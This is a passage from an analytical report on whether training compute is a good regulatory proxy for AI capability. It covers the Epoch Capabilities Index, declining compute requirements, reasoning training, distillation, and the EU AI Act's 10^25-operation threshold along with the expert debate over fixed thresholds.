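This is probably because a base model's score depends on one developer's choice of data and design, and on whether the model happens to answer in the required format. Once many people have trained the model further, the top scores come from the most successful attempts. Llama 3 8B alone had more than 600 versions on the leaderboard. Post-training raised scores most on IFEval and MATH Level 5 and much less on MMLU-Pro, probably because models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training.

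A separate analysis by model size supports the same conclusion. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Apparently, a small model can become excellent at competition mathematics, but broad knowledge still requires a larger one.

Zhang and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which summarises many scores with a few factors. Three factors accounted for about 95% of the differences between models. Only the first rose clearly with compute, while the other two stayed almost flat.

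They call this surprising, but the method makes it likely. It produces uncorrelated factors, so if compute closely follows the first factor, it can't closely follow the others. The first factor is probably the general ability that all the benchmarks share, and the others describe a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Compute would then indicate a model's overall ability but would be of little use for identifying what it is unusually good at, which matters for a regulator worried about one dangerous skill.

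This evidence comes mostly from models below the legal thresholds. Every base model that appears at least ten times in any period of the leaderboard data was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Zhang and colleagues also examined public results for frontier models. GPQA Diamond scores still rose with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock American mathematics competition showed no such pattern.

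### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can compare models only within a limited range, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind it:

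expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which determines how sharply scores rise. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model one unit above should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%.

Ho and colleagues estimated model capability and benchmark difficulty, which cannot be observed directly, by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This method can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores connect those benchmarks.

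Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change any expected score, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy language test, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark results. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

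A single scale is reasonable only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields, such as coding and mathematics. These correlations are high partly because the data include models released years apart, which almost any test would rank in the same order. They may be lower for benchmarks that cover only recent models.

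METR's time horizon, a measure outside the index, provides better evidence. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

A single score still doesn't show what a model specialises in. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one about working out locations from images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field, so a model built for biology could look weak on the index.

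Developers can also train for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that laboratories advertise with those they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress at the frontier, and the difference was not statistically significant.

In November 2026, Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian version of the method, which estimates a range of plausible values for each model. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Two weeks later, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on how the method treats perfect scores. The curve never reaches 100%, so no finite capability fits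 a perfect score exactly. With a slope of 1, treating a perfect score as 99% implies a capability 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and treating it as 99.9% implies 6.9. This mainly affects strong models on easy tests.

The index is useful for judging compute as a measure because its formula doesn't include compute, so a relationship between the two is an empirical finding.

### How fast the required compute falls

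Ho and colleagues describe that relationship as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the training method. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each family in the same way. The average was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, which makes a tenfold difference in compute worth only eight or nine months of overall progress.

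Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted only to match last year's capability could therefore divide the compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50, mostly because k differs between model families. The estimated yearly reduction is about 5-fold based on Llama, about 4-fold based on Llama 2, and 20-fold based on Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

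They also checked the result with a more direct method. They took a narrow band of capability, found the first model in it, and then looked for later models in the same band that used less compute than any before them. A line fitted through those models gives the yearly reduction in compute. Across ten overlapping bands, the reduction ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

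Ho and colleagues call this method "quite unreliable". They give the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute. Treating that as a monthly rate of progress would give 5^12, or about 240-million-fold a year. The difference came from the two companies' different choices, and the short gap between the releases turns it into an absurd rate. Each band also contained only 6 to 12 models, and the two highest results are not independent because their bands overlap.

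Estimating k instead from all models with known compute, whatever their training method, gives about 3-fold a year. Ho and colleagues expect this to be too low because it attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. A regression on both compute and release date gives about 20-fold a year, but newer models also tend to use more compute, so the two effects are hard to separate. A range of 3-fold to 10-fold a year seems reasonable, and it includes the 3-fold estimate that EPRI cites.

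If C0 is the compute that a capability needs today and g is the yearly reduction factor, the compute needed after t years is

C(t) = C0 / g^t.

For a capability that needs 10^26 operations today, the formula gives:

| Yearly reduction (g) | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
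| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 year |

If g is 3, a regulator who set a compute threshold to catch a particular capability would have about two years before a developer could reach that capability with a tenth of the compute. If g is 10, the regulator would have one year.

The formula assumes that g stays constant, but it can't stay constant at the extreme estimates. If compute requirements fell 400-fold a year for three years, a capability that needed 10^26 operations would need only 1.6 × 10^18, which a single A100 chip could perform in about an hour and a half. The formula also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this, and they suggest compute requirements might fall faster for large training runs than for small ones.

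C(t) also describes what is possible with the best available methods. A less skilled developer may need far more compute, and a new method may take time to spread from the laboratory that invented it.

### Predicting the frontier or a single model

These results support forecasts of the frontier better than predictions about one model. The best developers use good methods and have strong reasons to get the most from their chips, so the top scores at a given level of compute change fairly smoothly. A new kind of method can still make a frontier forecast inaccurate. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because of the first reasoning models.

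Training compute predicts a single model's capability much less precisely, even among leading models released at almost the same time. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and Grok 4's at 2.51, although Grok 4 took about five times as much compute to train. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would wrongly place Grok 4 above GPT-5.

Zhang and colleagues' curves are more useful for setting an approximate upper limit. A model trained with 10^24 operations probably can't score much above 42% on GPQA without a better method than those used by the models in the data. But the curves are drawn so that about 2% of models lie above each one, or 100 out of 5,000. The curves are accurate enough to help choose which models to examine first, but not to declare a model safe without testing it.

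In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than to track a fixed level of capability. This use depends less on predicting absolute ability. Better methods also undermine it less, because they tend to help all the leading developers, though the threshold must rise as training runs grow. The drawback is that a dangerous capability remains dangerous after it becomes common. If g is 6, a model trained with 10^25 operations could match today's 10^26 models in about 16 months, and by then it might be too small to be on the list.

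## Reasoning models and compute spent after pre-training

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Until about then, pre-training made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to an essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, so it hardly mattered how a regulator counted the rest.

o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, against 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on MATH Level 5, against 50%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, using less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute for the extra training. The same amount of additional pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

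### Reinforcement learning

OpenAI kept its method secret, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek published one for its R1 model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from the pre-trained network behind DeepSeek-V3 and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check. The network wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program rewarded the correct ones. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

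advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation cover the 16 answers. If four answers are right and earn 1 each, their advantage is 1.73, and the wrong answers get −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the network has nothing to learn from, so the method needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems. In early experiments, networks with 7 and 16 billion parameters hardly improved.

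The large network's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also became longer, with more checking and second attempts.

These operations count towards any total that includes post-training, but outsiders can badly misjudge how many there were. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* put the main round of reinforcement learning at 6.1 × 10^23, almost a fifth as much. DeepSeek had not yet said how many answers the model generated per training step, so Epoch AI assumed 65,536. Guo and colleagues later reported 512, over 10,400 steps. With Epoch AI's other assumptions, including an average answer of 4,000 tokens, the total falls to about 6 × 10^21, or 0.2% of pre-training. Answers four times as long would raise it to about 1%.

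The share is larger when measured in chip time. The same round took 101,000 chip-hours, about 4% of the 2.66 million that Epoch AI calculates for pre-training. This is probably because chips do much less arithmetic per second when a model writes an answer one token at a time. A regulator who estimated the round's operations from its chip-hours, assuming the utilisation typical of pre-training, could therefore overestimate them by a factor of 20.

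DeepSeek then used further rounds of training to make the finished R1, which brought the total to 147,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share the same pre-trained network, so comparing their scores shows the effect of different post-training.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% |
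| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 86.1% | 83.3% |

The gain is largest in mathematics, where a program can check answers with little compute. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The comparison probably understates the effect of reasoning training, because DeepSeek had already trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier reasoning model.

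Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* converts such gains into compute. It fits a curve that relates pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models, then uses it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, estimates range from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. These estimates rest on little data and on guesses about which base model OpenAI used. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, so no single multiplier describes every ability.

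### The same model with more time

Part of that gain comes from inference. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", which makes its output 10 to 20 times longer. Epoch AI compared both modes with the previous Claude model and attributes roughly half of the gain to reasoning training and half to longer thinking. A total of training compute would leave out the compute spent on longer thinking.

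A user can also spend more inference compute by asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. Guo and colleagues tried this on AIME 2024. The two distilled models in the table are smaller networks that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

| Model | Score with one answer | Score with a vote of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 83.3% |
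| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% |

The 7-billion-parameter model gained 28 percentage points without further training. With 64 answers, it outperformed R1 with one answer, although R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token.

The extra computation is small. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems. If the small model wrote as much, at two operations per parameter per token, each answer would take 1.2 × 10^14 operations and 64 answers would take 7.9 × 10^15. That total is about 12 times what R1 needs for one answer by the same rule, but a single A100 chip running at a tenth of its top speed could produce all 64 answers in about four minutes.

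Voting helped GPT-4o very little because the model rarely reached the right answer. Extra inference compute helps most after the right kind of training, so a regulator can't apply one standard correction for it either.

### Learning from other models

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to copy either the text that a larger "teacher" model writes or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. DeepSeek trained its students on text, using about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's solutions to reasoning problems. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, and each student went through them two or three times. For the 32-billion-parameter student, that comes to about 2 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the number used to pre-train V3.

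Guo and colleagues also gave the same 32-billion-parameter base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.2% on a programming benchmark, compared with 72.6% and 57.2% for the distilled version. Distillation took less compute and worked better, though the distilled version still scored below R1. They expect that going beyond the best existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

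According to Epoch AI, a distilled model's training compute total includes its own training but usually not that of the larger "teacher" model it learned from. Epoch AI's early example is DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Meta has since used distillation for its mid-sized and small Llama 4 models.

Developers also use larger models to write pre-training data. Microsoft used GPT-4o to write data for phi-4, and generating the text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. phi-4 scores 131.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.4, a difference well within the margin of error. This is a strong result for a small model, but it doesn't show how much the synthetic data contributed. The European rules count the operations used to generate such data, but President Biden's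 executive order, which is no longer in force, did not.

Some of this borrowing is accidental. Guo and colleagues report that V3's pre-training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek could hardly have counted the operations used to generate those answers.

### Epoch AI's three objections

Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-authors raise three objections to policies based on training compute. Google DeepMind has an interest in the outcome because it would have to comply with such policies, but DeepSeek's published figures support much of the argument.

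They first object that a compute total treats all operations as equal, when an operation spent on reasoning training can add far more capability than one spent on further pre-training. The essay puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at a fifth of pre-training compute. The published settings imply a much smaller share, which strengthens the objection.

Their second objection is that compute totals leave out some of the computation behind a model. Besides distillation, they point to reward models, separate networks that grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Developers may generate millions of answers to train a reward model, and the rules don't count that computation. OpenAI's researchers partly credited such a grader for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

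The last objection is that a model can become more capable after training. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, gives a Claude model access to files and tools, which makes it much better at programming without changing its parameters. The number of operations used in training stays the same however good the tools become.

The essay says the most capable models will probably keep coming from the largest budgets. It recommends, as Heim and Koessler do, that regulators keep using compute to choose which models deserve scrutiny, alongside capability tests and rules for whole companies or particular applications.

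### The change of slope

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. It fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release and another to 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The non-reasoning trend has no data after GPT-4.5 because Epoch AI counts every model since then as a reasoning model.

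Faster progress is a problem for a compute measure because training compute did not grow faster too. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than about three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI's o3 was one of them, and it scores 147.1 on the index, 21 points above the original GPT-4.

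It is less certain that reasoning training alone caused the change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1's release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. The exception was a test that allows only five attempts to write working code, without outside tools. Heavier reinforcement learning, longer answers and greater use of inference compute all arrived within a few months, so the data can't separate their effects.

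*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises the more basic problem that the index's intervals depend on modelling assumptions, so 14 points may represent different amounts of capability at different places on the scale. Benchmarks also change in response to the models, which could make several measures appear to speed up together. These problems cast more doubt on the exact ratio of 14 to 6 than on the comparison between V3 and R1, because both models took the same tests.

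### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the models of 2026

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores higher on the index (150.0 against 137.6). By Epoch's account, OpenAI got better returns from post-training a smaller model than from more pre-training, and pressure from competitors left it no time to apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale.

OpenAI's statements support only part of this. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, saying that the project aimed for "another 10x jump" and needed more than one cluster of chips. Ten times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 would be about 2 × 10^26 operations. Ho and colleagues' comparison with Grok 4 implies about 1 × 10^26 for GPT-5. These figures agree with Epoch AI that GPT-4.5 used more compute than GPT-5, but they differ by only a factor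 of two, and even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates can be wrong by a factor of three. The order is probably right, but the size of the gap is unknown. If the figures are correct, a threshold of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the stronger model.

The order might reverse if the compute count included experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall.

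Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not remain a small part of the total for long. Public figures for 2026 models are too sparse to test this prediction well. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. It projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027.

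Outside estimates for the largest 2026 models are higher. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a figure of about 10^27 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The calculation assumes 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40% utilisation, which gives 1.3 × 10^27. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses the same number for Mythos 5 and possibly GPT-5.5. These estimates are weak evidence of how much compute a company used, because they are based on what it could have done with its chips.

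### What a better count could include

Part of this problem with the measure may be temporary. Compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months, according to Epoch AI, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training starts at a tenth of pre-training and grows tenfold every four months, it catches up with a fixed pre-training budget in four months. Tripling it after that requires a large increase in the whole compute budget, which would show up in the total. However, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took at most 10^26 operations includes post-training. So at one leading developer, total compute for most models has stayed modest even as capability has risen.

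Large-scale inference also needs many chips, which regulators could monitor. Taking a vote over 64 answers from R1 requires about 4 × 10^16 operations for one problem and 4 × 10^22 for a million problems. Monitoring chips could therefore reveal someone running a vast number of AI agents, but not someone who needs a few good answers. Regulators would also have to monitor more than the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

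Regulators can't rely on a compute threshold to catch the capable teacher model that distillation requires. R1, for example, was trained with about a third of the compute set by the European threshold, and DeepSeek released its parameters for anyone to use.

A rule could add the teacher's computation to the student's total. The table applies different rules to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, assuming its base model was trained on as much data as Qwen2.5 72B.

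| What the rule counts | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Training on R1's examples only | 2 × 10^21 |
| The student's pre-training as well | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Writing the examples as well | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| The teacher's training as well | 6.8 × 10^24 |

Writing the examples adds only about 3 × 10^20 operations, not counting rejected answers. Including the teacher's training nearly doubles the total, but it remains below 10^25. With a larger teacher, a rule that counts the teacher's training could flag far too many models. A small model trained on a few thousand of Grok 4's answers would have 5 × 10^26 operations added to its total. A workable rule would need to set a minimum amount of teacher data, and developers would have to record where their data came from.

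Counting the compute used for reward models and for generating synthetic data would be easier, since the developer usually runs those jobs itself. Regulators could also give reasoning training extra weight, but the estimated multipliers range from 1 to 100 and depend on the benchmark. Regulators would need capability tests to choose the weight, and could then use the results directly.

None of these rules covers improvements after release. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a summary of the investor Nathan Benaich's annual report, describes an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM-5.1 solved 52.5% of 100 software repair tasks. It solved 65.5% after researchers changed its tools, the information it received and the feedback on its attempts. They did not change the model's parameters, so a perfect count of its training operations would have been the same before and after.

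## The European Union's line at 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to decide which developers of general-purpose models have extra duties. It also lets the developer and the regulator argue that the operation count misclassifies a particular model.

### How the presumption works

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The main test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 uses training compute as a proxy for this comparison and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

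Any developer of a general-purpose model must normally write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is above the line, its developer must also notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the line, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the developer may argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

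The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. Another criterion is the model's impact on the EU market, which is presumed to be high if the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. The annex also lists training compute, which can be indicated by the cost, duration or energy consumption of training. Energy use therefore has a small place in the European rule, as a proxy for compute, which is itself a proxy for capability.

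The Commission's power to designate models could in principle cover one such as DeepSeek's R1, which took about a third of the threshold compute. But the Commission has to find such a model first, and the Act does not require developers below the threshold to run the tests that would reveal a model's abilities.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a lower threshold. As a rule of thumb, they treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. A model that can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not count as general-purpose even if its training exceeded the threshold.

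The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For GPT-4, a third would be about 7 × 10^24 operations. This test would miss one of the most important recent kinds of modification. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with about 6% of V3's pre-training chip time and doubled the model's score on a mathematics competition. Another company doing the same work on V3 would have been far below the one-third threshold.

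### Which operations to count

Under the Act's recitals, the total includes computation meant to improve a model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. This leaves a lot to interpret. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published an external study of the problem by Erben and colleagues, who do not speak for the Commission.

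They give four reasons for using compute: it tracks capability, developers can estimate it in advance, outsiders can check it, and it tracks cost, so the rules apply to the companies with the most resources. Heim and Koessler gave the same reasons a year earlier, but Heim co-wrote both works, so the agreement is not independent support.

Erben and colleagues would count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They illustrate the second condition with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training the network on that move took about 10^11. The moves were useful mainly to that network at that stage of its training, so the rule counts the search. Leaving out the search would make the total about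 540 times smaller.

The rule leaves out most data that developers could reuse for other models. For example, a developer may have several models answer a set of questions and a stronger model grade the answers. The answers and grades could be used in many training runs, so the computation used to produce them would not count. This exclusion makes the accounting much easier, but it is hard to reconcile with a recital that explicitly mentions synthetic data.

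Developers would estimate the total once from their hardware and once from the model's size and data, then take the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the two estimates. The two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average in the study's comparison. For Llama 3 70B, the estimates given earlier, 9.8 × 10^24 and 6.3 × 10^24, would give 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the line.

Developers could also skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. A developer who left out almost that much could perform nearly 1.25 × 10^25 operations and report just under 10^25. This error matters little because the line is only a rough guess at where risk begins.

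To catch false reports, the study suggests investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This would also flag honest developers with better methods, but a regulator should want to examine an unusually efficient model anyway.

The study measures pre-training compute, which it says has become less correlated with capability because developers now get large gains from longer reasoning, synthetic data and self-play.

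Heim's own position changed quickly. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. The 2025 study recommends counting all computation that directly updates the parameters, and its authors admit that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

### Ten to twenty models

Erben and colleagues recommend targeting the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also recommend raising the line to 10^26, because they think 10^25 covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The two recommendations are compatible only for a short time.

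Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. The list runs to about mid-2025 and leaves out minor variants. Another 22 models are probably below the line, but Epoch AI can't confidently rule them out.

| Estimated training compute | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.2 × 10^25 | 12 | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large |
| 2.5 to 6.4 × 10^25 | 11 | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4.5 |
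| Over 10^26 | 2 | Grok 3, Claude Opus 4 |
| Over 10^25, with no exact estimate | 8 | o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Some of these estimates come from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so several models in the first row could be below the line. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 operations, about a third of what it would be if the model used ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, as OpenAI has suggested.

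In mid-2025, a line at 10^26 operations would have covered Grok 3, probably Claude Opus 4, and perhaps some of the eight models without estimates. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. On that projection, the number of models above the line would stay between 10 and 20 for less than a year.

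A moving line would keep the number of models above it steadier. One option in the Joint Research Centre study is to set the line at a tenth of the largest known training run. According to Epoch AI, a median of three notable new models a year have exceeded that level in the past, and its main projection rises to 11 a year by 2030. But the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run. Outside estimates in 2026 ranged from 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 to about 10^27 for Claude Mythos, which would put the line anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to about 10^26. A developer planning a long run also couldn't be sure where the line would be when the run finished.

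Whether the line should rise depends on its purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the line as training runs grow. A line meant to catch a particular dangerous ability should instead fall as methods improve.

The advice to raise the threshold to 10^26 operations looks worse now than it did in 2025, because the higher threshold would exclude some of Anthropic's 2026 frontier models even though they fit the Act's definition.

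### The dispute over fixed thresholds

Sara Hooker, who led the AI developer Cohere's research lab, argued in a widely cited 2024 critique of compute thresholds that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. She also argued that people who set fixed thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on the essay, splits the objection in two. It argues that compute does not determine capability, because data quality, network design and fine-tuning also matter, and that capability does not determine risk, which also depends on safety training and on where and how people use the model. The primer contrasts compute thresholds with the ones doctors use for low birth weight, which has a direct and well-established relationship to harm.

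Some of the primer's evidence is weaker than it looks. The primer notes that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, an older model with 22 times as many parameters. But Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, far fewer than Meta used for Llama, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute (3.8 × 10^24 operations against 7.2 × 10^23). Compute still fails to predict which model is more capable, but the gap is much smaller than the parameter counts suggest.

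Cohere also wrote that existing models were unlikely to meet the current thresholds. That was probably right for the American threshold of 10^26 operations, but Epoch AI's list includes several earlier models above the EU's threshold of 10^25, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

Heim and Koessler, replying to Hooker, grant that she identifies relevant problems but say she misdescribes existing regulations and overlooks the limited purpose of a threshold. Regulators can use one to choose which models to test and to make companies spend enough on understanding them. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests and risk estimates track danger better, but consider them too slow and difficult to serve as the first filter.

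Both sides regard compute as an imperfect proxy, expect thresholds to need updating and see a place for other measures. They disagree about whether such a crude proxy is good enough even for choosing which models to examine.

A model's abilities can jump suddenly as training compute grows. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article that defends thresholds as filters, describes how OpenAI's early GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance rose sharply. Defenders of thresholds see such jumps as a reason to test the largest models, while Hooker concludes from them that nobody knows where to put the line. Both conclusions are reasonable. The arithmetic jump came at one five-hundredth of the European threshold of 10^25 operations, and it gives no reason to expect the next jump at that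 threshold.

They also disagree about which harms deserve attention. Heim and Koessler are concerned with large-scale harm from the most capable models, while the primer warns that compute thresholds could draw safety researchers away from harms that smaller models already cause. Better data on compute would not settle this disagreement, because it is about priorities.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece, argues that without a threshold, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which would ruin many start-ups. It concedes that models like o1 weaken the case for using training compute. As what it calls "a bit of a fudge", it suggests also covering models below the threshold that match the abilities of those above it.

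A regulator could also use ordinary benchmark scores to decide which smaller models need the expensive tests. The scores would arrive only after training, so they could add to an early notice based on compute but not replace it. This matters because Heim and Koessler's defence of the compute filter works much better for false alarms than for misses. Testing can clear a harmless model that the filter flags, but a dangerous model that the filter misses is never tested unless something else brings it to the regulator's attention.

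Other experts are divided too. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 of them in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Compute thresholds alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
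| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The experts in the survey disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute. Overall, their answers show lukewarm support for the limited role that Heim and Koessler propose for it.

Private-sector experts leaned slightly against using compute to choose systems for scrutiny, averaging −0.17, while the other experts averaged 0.79. Companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, which may explain some of the gap. The private-sector sample also seems tiny. All five averages Schuett and colleagues report for it are multiples of one-twelfth, so they may come from as few as 12 people. The survey began only days after OpenAI released o1, too early for most respondents to have taken reasoning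 models into account.

### Enforcement and the pressure to raise the line

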